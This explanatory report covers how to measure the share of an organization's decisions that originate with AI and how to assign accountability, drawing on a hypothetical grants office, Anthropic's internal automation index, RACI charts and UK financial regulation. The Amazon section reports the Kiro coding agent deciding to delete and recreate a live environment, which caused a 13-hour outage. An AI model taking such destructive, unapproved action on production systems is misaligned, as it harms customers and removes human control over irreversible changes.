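The 99% figure depends on treating a low rank as advice to refuse. If only a written recommendation counts as an origin, the software originated 190 of the 1,000 outcomes, or 19%, because the 800 unread applications had none. Someone could also argue that those 800 refusals originated with whoever set the cut-off at 200. The 10 reversals are also hard to classify, since each began with an AI draft but ended with the panel's own result.

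A match does not show that the panel would have chosen differently on its own. If only 60 of the panel's 100 favorites reached the shortlist, as in the earlier calculation, and the panel funded those 60 plus 40 others, the software changed 80 outcomes, because 40 applicants won grants they would not otherwise have won and 40 missed out. That is 8% of all outcomes, and it means 40% of the grants went to different applicants. These figures would be different if, without the software, the panel had read applications in order of arrival instead of reading them all.

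Weighting decisions by money also changes the share. If the 200 shortlisted applicants asked for $60,000 on average and the other 800 asked for $20,000, the unread applications made up 80% of the cases but 57% of the money requested.

Sometimes a person and a system find the same case. At the insurer If, 23 of 26 investigations had an AI flag and 21 had a handler's report, so crediting each side with every case it found would make the shares add up to well over 100%.

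### How much of its own research does Claude lead?

The fullest published attempt to measure the share of decisions that originate with AI covers a single company. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, created an index of how far Claude has automated the company's own AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

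The index uses a scale from AL0 to AL5. Epoch AI, a research organization, developed the scale while listing more than sixty tasks involved in AI R&D, and rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how much its researchers thought current AI automated it. For August, Anthropic's results were:

| Level | What AI does | Share of measured work |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person | None |
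| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Performs large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Gives lighter help or none | Less than 10% |

The same ratings therefore give an AI share of 0%, 26% or more than 90%, depending on which level counts as an origin.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

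Claude rated its own work, which is an obvious weakness but is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If the rater had wrongly labeled 10% of human-led work as AI-led in both months, the February figure would have been around 10% even if Claude had led nothing. It was below 1%, so any constant error of that kind must have been tiny. An error that grew over time could still have inflated the August figure. For example, if agents wrote more of the work records by August, those records may have described the agents' part in more detail than people's instructions.

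Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. People outside the company could partly address these problems by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

The index also measures tasks rather than decisions. A researcher who tells Claude to find out why a training run failed has decided what Claude should work on, and Claude then makes dozens of smaller choices. A task at AL4 therefore contains both kinds of decision, and the 26% figure cannot separate them. An index that treated all 378 of the finest categories equally would also give cleaning up a data file the same weight as choosing the design of the next model.

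METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous contributions. This is consistent with an index that has a great deal of work at AL3 and none at AL5. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

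### Who wrote the code?

Software companies more often publish the share of code that AI wrote. Anthropic put this at more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, and at more than 90% of code contributions in September, in the filing for its planned stock market listing. By the company's own measures, Claude led a quarter of its R&D work at about the same time. These figures are compatible because an engineer can choose what to build, specify how it should work and have Claude write every line.

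Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a group of changes. The filing also does not state how much of the code people change before it goes into use.

Another number in the filing shows why the definition matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer went from 100 lines a day to 4,500 and Claude wrote exactly 90% of the new total, the engineer would be writing 450 lines a day by hand, more than four times their entire daily output in 2024. More likely, Claude's share of the lines is close to 98%, or Anthropic measures contributions by something other than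 volume.

The figure changes much more with a different denominator. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That number covers one tool across a huge number of projects, many of them unrelated to Anthropic.

More code also does not mean proportionally more results. According to a Financial Times column by John Burn-Murdoch, quoted in DeLong's *Programmer "Productivity"*, coders using AI tools created or edited almost 300% more files, submitted 150% more work for review and produced 30% more full releases, while downloads did not increase. An estimate of the share of decisions originating with AI would be far higher if it counted files rather than releases.

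Code counts can still be useful. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one. His estimate still shows how to turn a count of code into a claim about research, which requires a model of how much coding contributes to research overall.

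### Counting the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic has also tried to count decisions directly, though among its customers. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change.

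On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Separate figures are more informative than a single share because they show which kind of decision people kept. A single share would also depend on how finely the classifier divided the work. In a session with five decisions of each kind, these rates would give people 45% of the total. If the classifier split the same execution work into 45 smaller decisions, people's share would fall to 25%, even though they had just as much control.

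The study also gives a reason not to treat a high AI share as a sign that people have lost control. When users appeared to be experts in the task, each prompt led Claude to take about 12 actions and write 3,200 words, compared with about five actions and 600 words for novices. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. On the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded 15% of the time, while the rate was 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. People who knew what they wanted could apparently delegate more of the work and still get the result they wanted.

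That interpretation relies on Claude's judgment of who was an expert, which it based partly on how precisely users framed their directions and how often they corrected it. The classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, but that is a modest standard, and two models can make the same mistakes. The study also left out sessions that run without a person in the conversation, which make up a substantial share of use. Including them would probably raise Claude's share of decisions.

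### Estimating how much text AI wrote

If logs are missing or staff used a chatbot without recording it, an organization can look for traces of AI in the writing itself. Deciding whether AI wrote a particular document is hard. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* (2024), on AI-generated peer reviews, cites a competition in detecting fake papers, which concluded that detectors perform too poorly on text unlike their training data to be used in practice. Estimating the share of AI-written text in a large collection is easier because it does not require classifying individual documents.

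*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) applied such a method to peer reviews at AI conferences, the assessments that help organizers choose which papers to accept. It treats the collection as a mixture in which a fraction α of the text follows the word patterns of AI writing and the remaining 1 − α follows those of human writing. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of a text *x* under the human pattern and *Q*(*x*) is its probability under the AI pattern, the log-likelihood of *n* texts is

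```
L(α) = Σ log[ (1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α Q(xᵢ) ],   summed over i = 1 … n
```

The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of α that makes this sum largest, which is the mixture under which the observed texts are most probable.

The researchers learned the human pattern from past years' reviews that they knew people had written. They learned the AI pattern from reviews of the same papers that they had a language model write. They then tested the method on other texts of known origin.

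One word is enough to show how the estimate works. Suppose "notably" appears in 5% of sentences by people and 25% of sentences by AI. In 1,000 sentences from a collection of unknown origin, it appears in 90, or 9%. The mixture has to satisfy

```
0.05 (1 − α) + 0.25 α = 0.09
```

which gives α = 0.2, so the best estimate is that AI wrote 20% of the sentences.

Two kinds of error affect this figure. The first is chance. With 1,000 sentences, the plausible range is about 11% to 29%, but with 100,000 it narrows to between 19% and 21%.

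More text does not reduce the second kind of error. If people have picked up "notably" from reading AI output and now use it in 7% of their own sentences, the true share is about 11%, and the old baseline gives an estimate nearly twice as high. If the organization's software uses "notably" in only 15% of its sentences, the true share is 40%. Using many words helps unless their rates all shift in the same direction. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that uses the same framework, found that estimates stayed accurate when the test texts came from a different prompt than the one used to learn the AI pattern. That is reassuring about differences in the software's word use, but not about changes in how people write.

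A baseline can also be wrong for some groups of writers. Researchers who write in a second language, for example, may use certain words more than others do, and a common baseline could cause this habit to be counted as AI use. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) therefore estimates α twice for each combination of country and academic field, once with a baseline pooled across all groups and once with the group's own. It also runs a placebo test on publications from 2021, before tools like ChatGPT were available, so any AI share the method finds in them is an error. If it found 4% for one group in 2021, an estimate of 6% for the same group in 2025 would call for caution.

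Some studies take their baseline from related writing. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) studied biomedical papers using word frequencies from bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before peer review, because the subjects overlap. It calculated the probability of each sentence by multiplying the probabilities that each word is present or absent. This treats words as independent, although some words tend to occur together.

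The grants office could make unusually good baselines because it has assessments its staff wrote before it bought the software and every draft the software has produced since. It could use them to estimate how much of its final assessments is AI text, including text from private chatbots if they write in a similar way, but it could not tell which assessments contained that text.

Even a perfect estimate would measure who wrote the words, not who made the judgment. An officer might read an application closely, decide to refuse it and have a chatbot write up her notes. The result would count as AI text even though the decision was hers. Another officer might accept the software's recommendation without opening the file and write the justification herself, and her assessment would count as human-written.

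### Asking people instead

An organization could also ask managers what share of their decisions AI makes. Consultancies publish many surveys of executives about AI, but some also sell advice on adopting it, so they benefit when its use looks widespread. Even a neutral survey would be hard to interpret, because each respondent makes the four choices privately. At the grants office, the director might honestly answer "none", since the panel approves every grant, while the head of IT might honestly answer "nearly all" about the same process.

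People also find it hard to judge how much AI contributes to their own work. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up doesn't directly produce the same gain for a company.

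More careful surveys reduce these problems but do not remove them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median reported gain was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for the value of participants' work. A survey that asked only about speed would have found a much larger effect. The answers were mostly consistent, but METR still saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

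In a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of staff about their use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. These surveys asked about productivity, but an executive's estimate of how colleagues make their decisions is likely to be less accurate, since she is describing work she has not done herself.

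Logs are better evidence than surveys of how often an AI output came before a decision, because a second analyst can repeat the count or apply a different definition to the same data. Surveys are more useful for what logs don't record, such as whether a panel member read only the draft or an officer used a private chatbot.

### How to get the figure you want

An organization can change its origin share without changing how it makes decisions, most simply by splitting or combining decisions when it counts them. The grants office refused 800 applicants with one signed list. If it counts the list as a single decision, it made 201 decisions, and the share that nobody considered individually falls from 80% to 0.5%. It could instead count each refusal separately and divide each of the panel's 200 cases into five decisions, on eligibility, budget, track record, local need and the amount of the grant.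 The total would then be 1,800 decisions, and the share would be 44%.

Counting trivial decisions can distort the share that originates with AI. If staff also make 9,000 small choices during the round, such as which meeting room to book, and the office counts them, the share of decisions that match the software's output falls from 99% to 9.9%. Counting small decisions by AI can likewise make people's share look too low. Mint reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026 to see how often its monitoring software blocked one. If each counted as much as a manager's choice of research project, people's share of the company's decisions would be close to zero.

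Weighting by time is no more reliable. AI agents at Anthropic first worked more hours than people did in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. By August, employees' interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the agents' hours included this waiting, they were active for only about 1.2 hours for each hour the employee worked.

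An office that wants to report a low AI share could have an officer type "refuse" or "fund" beside each case before she opens the AI draft. The record would show that every decision began with a person, even if she filled in all 200 boxes in a couple of minutes. A company that sells AI has an incentive to report a high share. Infobae cites the news site AI News Today as observing that Anthropic's 90% figure also works as advertising, because the company sells the product that wrote the code.

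AI's share can also rise without staff losing control of the decisions they were already making. If a bank's staff decide 200 large loans a year and the bank adds a small-loan product for which software makes 1,800 decisions a year, AI's share of its lending decisions rises from zero to 90%, but staff control the large loans as before. Reporting the two products separately would make this clear.

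*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a newsletter post by astrangeattractor, argues that no single metric captures how far AI has automated AI research, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. It adds that companies might disclose the most sensitive metrics only to governments or outside auditors. The grants office could likewise publish the number of applicants, the number whose applications a person read, and the number of AI recommendations the panel reversed. Readers could then calculate whichever share they cared about.

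The office would still have to settle what counts as one decision before counting. A reasonable rule is to count one decision for each applicant affected, so signing a list of 800 counts as 800 decisions. The rule works less well for a choice such as replacing the ranking software, which affects every applicant in every later round but might be counted as a single decision.

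## Who is listed as responsible, and who takes the blame?

Replacing the ranking software changes every applicant's chances in every later round, so somebody at the grants office ought to answer for it. Many organizations settle such questions with a responsibility matrix, a table with a row for each task and a column for each role. The best-known version is RACI, whose name comes from the letters that go in the cells:

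- Responsible: someone who does the work. Several people can share this role.
- Accountable: the person who answers for the action or decision.
- Consulted: someone who gives a view beforehand, in a two-way exchange.
- Informed: someone who hears about it afterwards.

*Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) gives these definitions and adds the rule that a task can have only one accountable person. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes that person as having "yes or no authority" over the activity, so an A in the chart marks a decision right. The one-person rule guards against what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which a group fails and nobody can work out which member was responsible. If three managers share accountability for the cut-off, each can assume that another checked it.

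RACI comes from management practice, and *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) notes that little scientific literature supports it. It is useful because it makes people compare what a person thinks her job is, what her colleagues think it is, and what she does. At the grants office, officers may assume the panel checks drafts against applications, while the panel assumes the officers have already done so. Filling in the chart together would reveal the misunderstanding before a false claim about an applicant's experience got through.

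RAPID, an alternative to RACI from the consulting firm Bain & Company, has separate roles for people who recommend, agree, perform, give input and decide. It suits AI-prepared decisions better in one respect, because RACI has no letter for a recommendation. Under RACI, software that drafts "refuse" has either done the work or been consulted, and consultation is supposed to be two-way, which is hard when the software's output is a score. But RAPID's "decide", like RACI's A, goes to whoever formally decides, so the chart would look the same whether the panel reversed half the drafts or none.

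### A chart for the grants office

Suppose the office fills in a RACI chart in the usual way, with columns only for people:

| Task | Director | Head of grants | Grants officers | Panel chair | Panel members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the cut-off at 200 | I | A, R | C | C | |
| Rank the applications | | A | R | I | |
| Draft the assessments | | A | R | | I |
| Approve or refuse | I | I | C | A | R |
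| Hear appeals | I | A, R | C | C | |

The chart follows the rule that every row has exactly one A, but it is still misleading. The officers have the R for ranking, although they only start the software. The "approve or refuse" row covers both the panel's 200 cases and the signed list of 800, so the chair appears accountable for 800 refusals that never reached her panel. The head of grants also hears appeals against a ranking she is accountable for.

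Software can find conflicts like the one over appeals. Many organizations draw their procedures in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes, and some run their work from these diagrams. Cabanillas, Resinas and Ruiz-Cortés, in *Automated Resource Assignment in BPMN Models Using RACI Matrices*, use the RACI chart to work out who should do each step in the diagram. Before any work starts, a later prototype by Cabanillas, Resinas and colleagues (2015) can answer questions about who does what. The grants office could use such a tool to check whether anyone would end up hearing an appeal against her own decision, or whether the panel could still decide if the chair were ill.

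These checks show that the roles are consistent on paper, but the chart may have no effect once work begins. *A template-based approach for responsibility management in executable business processes*, by the three researchers who combined RACI with BPMN, explains that process software handles only the role of performing a task. Someone has to add accountability and consultation by hand as extra steps. Otherwise a case moves forward even if the accountable person has done nothing.

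Checking afterwards also takes more data than most offices keep. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020) lists what a RACI check needs besides the event and its cause: who was accountable, who was consulted, what they discussed and who was informed. The grants office's event log has one field for the performer and none for these other details.

### The rows that are missing

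The office's chart describes one round. It leaves out everything that people do to the software between rounds, where much of the control over the 800 unopened applications lies. A fuller chart would add rows like these:

| Task | Possible accountable person | What can happen if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Change the ranking criteria or their weights | Head of grants | A new weight moves small charities below the cut-off |
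| Edit the drafting prompt | Head of grants | Drafts stop mentioning local need |
| Accept a new model from the vendor | Head of IT | Rankings shift halfway through a round |
| Test the software after a change | Panel chair | Nobody notices that it cannot read scanned budgets |
| Sign the list of unopened applications | Head of grants | The signature belongs to whoever was in that day |
| Switch the software off | Head of grants | Everyone waits for someone else |
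| Find earlier cases with the same error | Director | Only the applicant who complained gets a new decision |

A prompt is especially easy to overlook because editing it feels like tidying the wording. An officer who changes "note any limits to the applicant's experience" to "note whether the applicant lacks experience" has arguably changed the funding policy.

*HADA* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI agents with an organization's goals, has a RACI matrix for loan decisions that covers eight activities, including setting goals, redeveloping the model, correcting bias and auditing afterwards. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) lists version control and configuration changes among the things an organization should record.

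The vendor needs a column too, but an internal chart can't bind another company. If the contract lets the vendor replace the model without notice, the head of IT can't approve or reject the change, and the chart is wrong to list her as accountable for it. To be accountable, she would need advance notice and the right to stay on the old version for a while.

### Can software be "responsible"?

The loan matrix in *HADA* has a column for the AI system, which carries out tasks such as issuing decisions and logging audits. The argument for including the system is that R (responsible) marks whoever does the work, and in the grants office the software does the ranking. Listing the grants officer instead would misrecord who did the ranking, just as running the software under her login would.

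*Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* redefines "responsible" and "accountable" for machines. The responsible entity is the one whose actions caused the outcome, and the accountable one is the person or institution that knows about the machine's actions and can change them. A machine can then be listed as responsible without being treated as guilty. An investigator still has to look beyond the machine, since there is little point in punishing it.

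The case against listing software as responsible is that the word means more than "did it". *Designing for Accountable Agents* distinguishes responsibility as an obligation to perform a task from responsibility as a causal link to a failure. It also describes a growing use of the word to cover personal culpability and professional ethics. An AI system can cause a failure, but it is much more doubtful that it can have an obligation, and few people would say a ranking tool has professional ethics. In practice, an officer who sees the software's R may also conclude that checking the ranking is no longer her job.

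Most of this disagreement goes away if the software gets its own letter, say P for "performs", and R is reserved for people. The ranking row would then have a P for the AI system, an R for the officer who checks its work and an A for the head of grants. If no officer has time to check the ranking, the row should have no R, which would be accurate but awkward to show to a regulator.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

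An office also has to choose how much to hand over to AI. The AI Decision Matrix in MIT CISR's June 2026 briefing sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data settle the answer) and risk (how bad a mistake would be). It uses "consequential" more narrowly than usual, only for decisions that are both clear-cut and risky.

| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One New Zealand |
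|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts; a person watches for patterns | Grouping customers for marketing |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set limits and handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People experiment with AI | Ideas for a campaign |
| Strategic | High | High | People lead; AI supplies analysis | Balancing demand and network capacity |

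The matrix is based on the same 30 executive interviews as the rest of the briefing (29 according to the figure caption). The briefing predicts that companies that get the allocation right will move faster and reduce risk, but it doesn't compare their results with those of companies that allocate decisions differently.

MIT CISR's decision categories are also harder to apply than they look. Refusing a grant is ambiguous because sensible panel members disagree, and its risk depends on whose losses count. MIT CISR defines high risk mainly by financial, operational or reputational damage. Wrongly refusing $20,000 to a small charity does the office almost no harm, though it might close the charity. A manager who counts the office's losses would call the decision exploratory, and one who counts the applicant's would call it strategic. Ranking applications is ambiguous too, because the data don't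 settle who deserves the money, but a manager could miss this if the software gives the same application the same score every time.

The briefing describes a rule at One New Zealand that every AI agent must have a named business owner, accountable for its results, before it goes into use. For an agent that reconciles financial records, the owner was the chief financial officer, and a finance manager working in the AI team looked after the agent from day to day. In RACI terms, the chief financial officer was accountable and the manager was responsible. This arrangement works if the chief financial officer hears about problems from the manager and has time to act on them.

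### The moral crumple zone

A chart lists who is accountable in advance, but after something goes wrong, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had limited control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

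One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

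In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of this type, but not on this plane. Elish points out that under certification rules, an autopilot that hands over control as specified has not malfunctioned, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

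Elish's most recent case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software misclassified the woman, and its self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that police might seek charges against the backup driver. Investigators published their preliminary findings about the software two months later. The driver may have been watching a show on her phone, so she was hardly blameless, but she, rather than Uber, was facing possible prosecution when Elish wrote.

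Elish also discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way of seeing the fault. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Early publicity therefore seems to affect who is blamed, because reporters need a culprit before investigators have finished.

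Elish picked her cases to illustrate a pattern and studied mainly American news coverage, so her cases can't show how common the pattern is. The operators did make mistakes in each accident, so it is hard to tell how much of the blame was unfair. An organization could learn more about its own habits by writing down whom staff blame when an error is discovered, then comparing that with what the records later show. For the page 31 refusal, staff would probably first blame the officer who edited the draft.

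### "User error" at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI tools had contributed to outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the claims. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change.

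Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It said that the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

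The two accounts are compatible, because the deletion required both the engineer's broad permissions and Kiro's choice to delete rather than make a gentler repair. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't show that a person would have. Amazon's statement also leaves out what the engineer asked Kiro to do and whether anyone saw the plan before Kiro carried it out.

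"User error" also puts the fault at the final step, though somebody gave the role its permissions and somebody allowed changes to live systems without a second approval. *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* (Jacobs) mentions a reported company goal for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to clear the tool. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A company might reasonably do that after a purely human mistake, but it means Amazon could have prevented the outage, while the engineer alone might not have been able to. The case fits Elish's pattern only in part, since Amazon's statement doesn't identify the engineer and blames access controls that the company itself maintains.

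A second dispute followed in March, over failures of Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. The deletion could have been a cover-up or the correction of a mistake. Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and described it as user error. By Amazon's own account, the engineer acted on false information from software, much like the panel that refused the page 31 application.

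One Amazon team has since described a clearer division of work in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026). An agent investigates alarms and writes a diagnosis, and the engineer on call decides what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. The post is on Kiro's own blog, so it presents the product favorably, but separating the power to diagnose from the power to make changes would have blocked the deletion that the Financial Times described.

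### Four questions for each accountable person

A person can fairly answer for an AI-assisted task if she has four things. Each comes with a question that the office can check:

- Authority to refuse: has anyone in this post ever said no, and did the refusal stand?
- Information: can she see the material that the software worked from, and does she know enough to judge it?
- Time: do the hours available, divided by the number of cases, allow her to look?
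- Means to stop the system: can she halt it herself, and can the office carry on without it?

Elish's cases show why the means or authority to act cannot make up for a lack of information or time. The operators at Three Mile Island could shut off the pumps but lacked information, and shutting them off made the accident worse. The pilots of Flight 447 had final authority over the plane but only a few minutes to make sense of contradictory alarms.

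These are the answers for the grants office if the director takes over appeals:

| Accountable person | Authority to refuse | Information | Time | Means to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel chair, for the panel's decisions | Yes | Drafts, and applications on request | No, 108 seconds a draft | Can reject a draft but not halt the drafting |
| Head of grants, for the ranking | Yes | Weak, unless someone samples the unopened pile | Yes, between rounds | Yes, if staff can still sort applications without it |
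| Director, for appeals | Yes | Only if the records survive | Yes, while appeals are few | Yes |

When an answer is no, the office can either supply what is missing or list someone who has it as accountable instead. The chair can't create more hours, but the head of grants can shorten the shortlist or pay for more readers, so she should answer for errors that come from the caseload. The chair would remain accountable for the cases her panel had time to examine.

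Senior people could use the test to excuse ignorance that came from never asking. So if someone could have obtained what she lacked, that should count against her. A director who turned down a request for a sample of unopened applications can't complain later that nobody told her about the scanned budgets.

### Does strict responsibility make people careful?

One could object that this test is too lenient, because the chair has less reason to look closely if she can escape blame by pointing to her workload than if she is strictly responsible. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since society can't hold machines to account in the same way. A person who expects to take the blame also has a reason to ask hard questions before she accepts the role, and at One New Zealand an owner who asked them could delay an agent until she was satisfied.

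Penalizing a reviewer for missed errors works only up to a point, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one draft in 20 contains a serious error, that checking a draft takes nine minutes and always finds the error, and that every missed error eventually comes to light. If the penalty for each missed error is equivalent to two hours of the reviewer's time, a nine-minute check saves her only six minutes on average, so she has no selfish reason to do it. If the office doubles the penalty, the check saves her 12 minutes and becomes worthwhile. But in six hours she can check only 40 of the 200 drafts, and raising the penalty again would not get the other 160 checked.

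Fear of blame could also distort a reviewer's decisions. She can protect herself by refusing any doubtful application, because a wrongly refused applicant rarely learns enough to complain, whereas a bad grant tends to come to light when the money disappears.

Distrust of AI-written code doesn't seem to be enough to make developers check it carefully. In a survey of 1,100 developers that TechTarget cites, 96% did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. An analyst quoted in the article blames pressure to deliver faster. The survey came from SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool and benefits if people worry about AI-written code.

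Strict responsibility makes more sense higher up in the organization. If the head of grants is responsible for every serious error in a round, whoever made it, she has a reason to pay for reading time, require drafts to cite pages and reject a vendor's untested update. The reviewer can't do any of those things, however heavily she would be penalized for an error.

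## Does naming one accountable person work?

A UK parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that top bankers escaped blame for failures on their watch by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. In response, the UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, which makes named individuals at banks answer for parts of the business. It has since extended the regime to most regulated financial firms. British regulators now rely on it for AI as well, so its record is the best available test of whether naming an accountable person changes anything.

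The regime has three layers. A regulator must approve most senior managers before they start. Firms certify each year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. Conduct rules, such as a duty to act with due skill and care, cover nearly everyone else.

### Statements, maps and reasonable steps

Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she answers for. Banks, insurers and the largest other firms must also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. In RACI terms, a statement lists one person's As and the map is the whole chart. The map is meant to expose gaps, such as nobody being responsible for the software that sorts complaints, even when each statement looks complete on its own.

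A manager is not automatically liable when something goes wrong in her area. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize her under the regime's "duty of responsibility" only by showing three things:

- she was a senior manager at the time;
- she was responsible for managing the activity concerned;
- she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

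The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets. Under its guidance, whether the accountable person took reasonable steps depends on what she knew or should have known, whether she delegated to a capable person, and whether she kept checking on that person. The FCA has committed not to judge her with hindsight.

Parliament originally put the burden of proof on senior managers. The 2013 law presumed a manager responsible unless she could show that she had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped the presumption before the regime began.

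An invented example shows why it mattered who had the burden of proof. Suppose 100 firms break a rule, and 70 of the managers responsible had taken reasonable steps while 30 had not. Records are patchy, so 40% of the careful managers can't prove what they did, while 20% of the careless ones have convincing paperwork. If managers must prove they took reasonable steps, the regulator penalizes 24 careless managers and 28 careful ones. If the regulator must prove they didn't, and can do so for a third of the careless managers, it penalizes 10 and lets 20 go. Putting the burden on managers catches more than twice as many careless managers, but more than half the people penalized had taken reasonable steps.

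Better records would improve either version. AI complicates this, because a manager can now have software write up deliberations that never took place.

### No separate role for AI

UK regulators have considered adding an AI role to the regime. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* describes the options in their consultation: give one senior manager specific responsibility for AI, add AI to existing managers' statements, or issue guidance on reasonable steps. According to the regulators' 2023 summary of the replies, most respondents thought the existing framework was enough.

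Parliament returned to the question on January 20, 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee published its report on AI in financial services. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee concluded that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have before they answer for harm that AI causes. The guidance would clarify the existing duty rather than create a new role.

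In responses dated April 16 (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025), the FCA relied on what it already had. It referred to a 2024 document on how the regime applies to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

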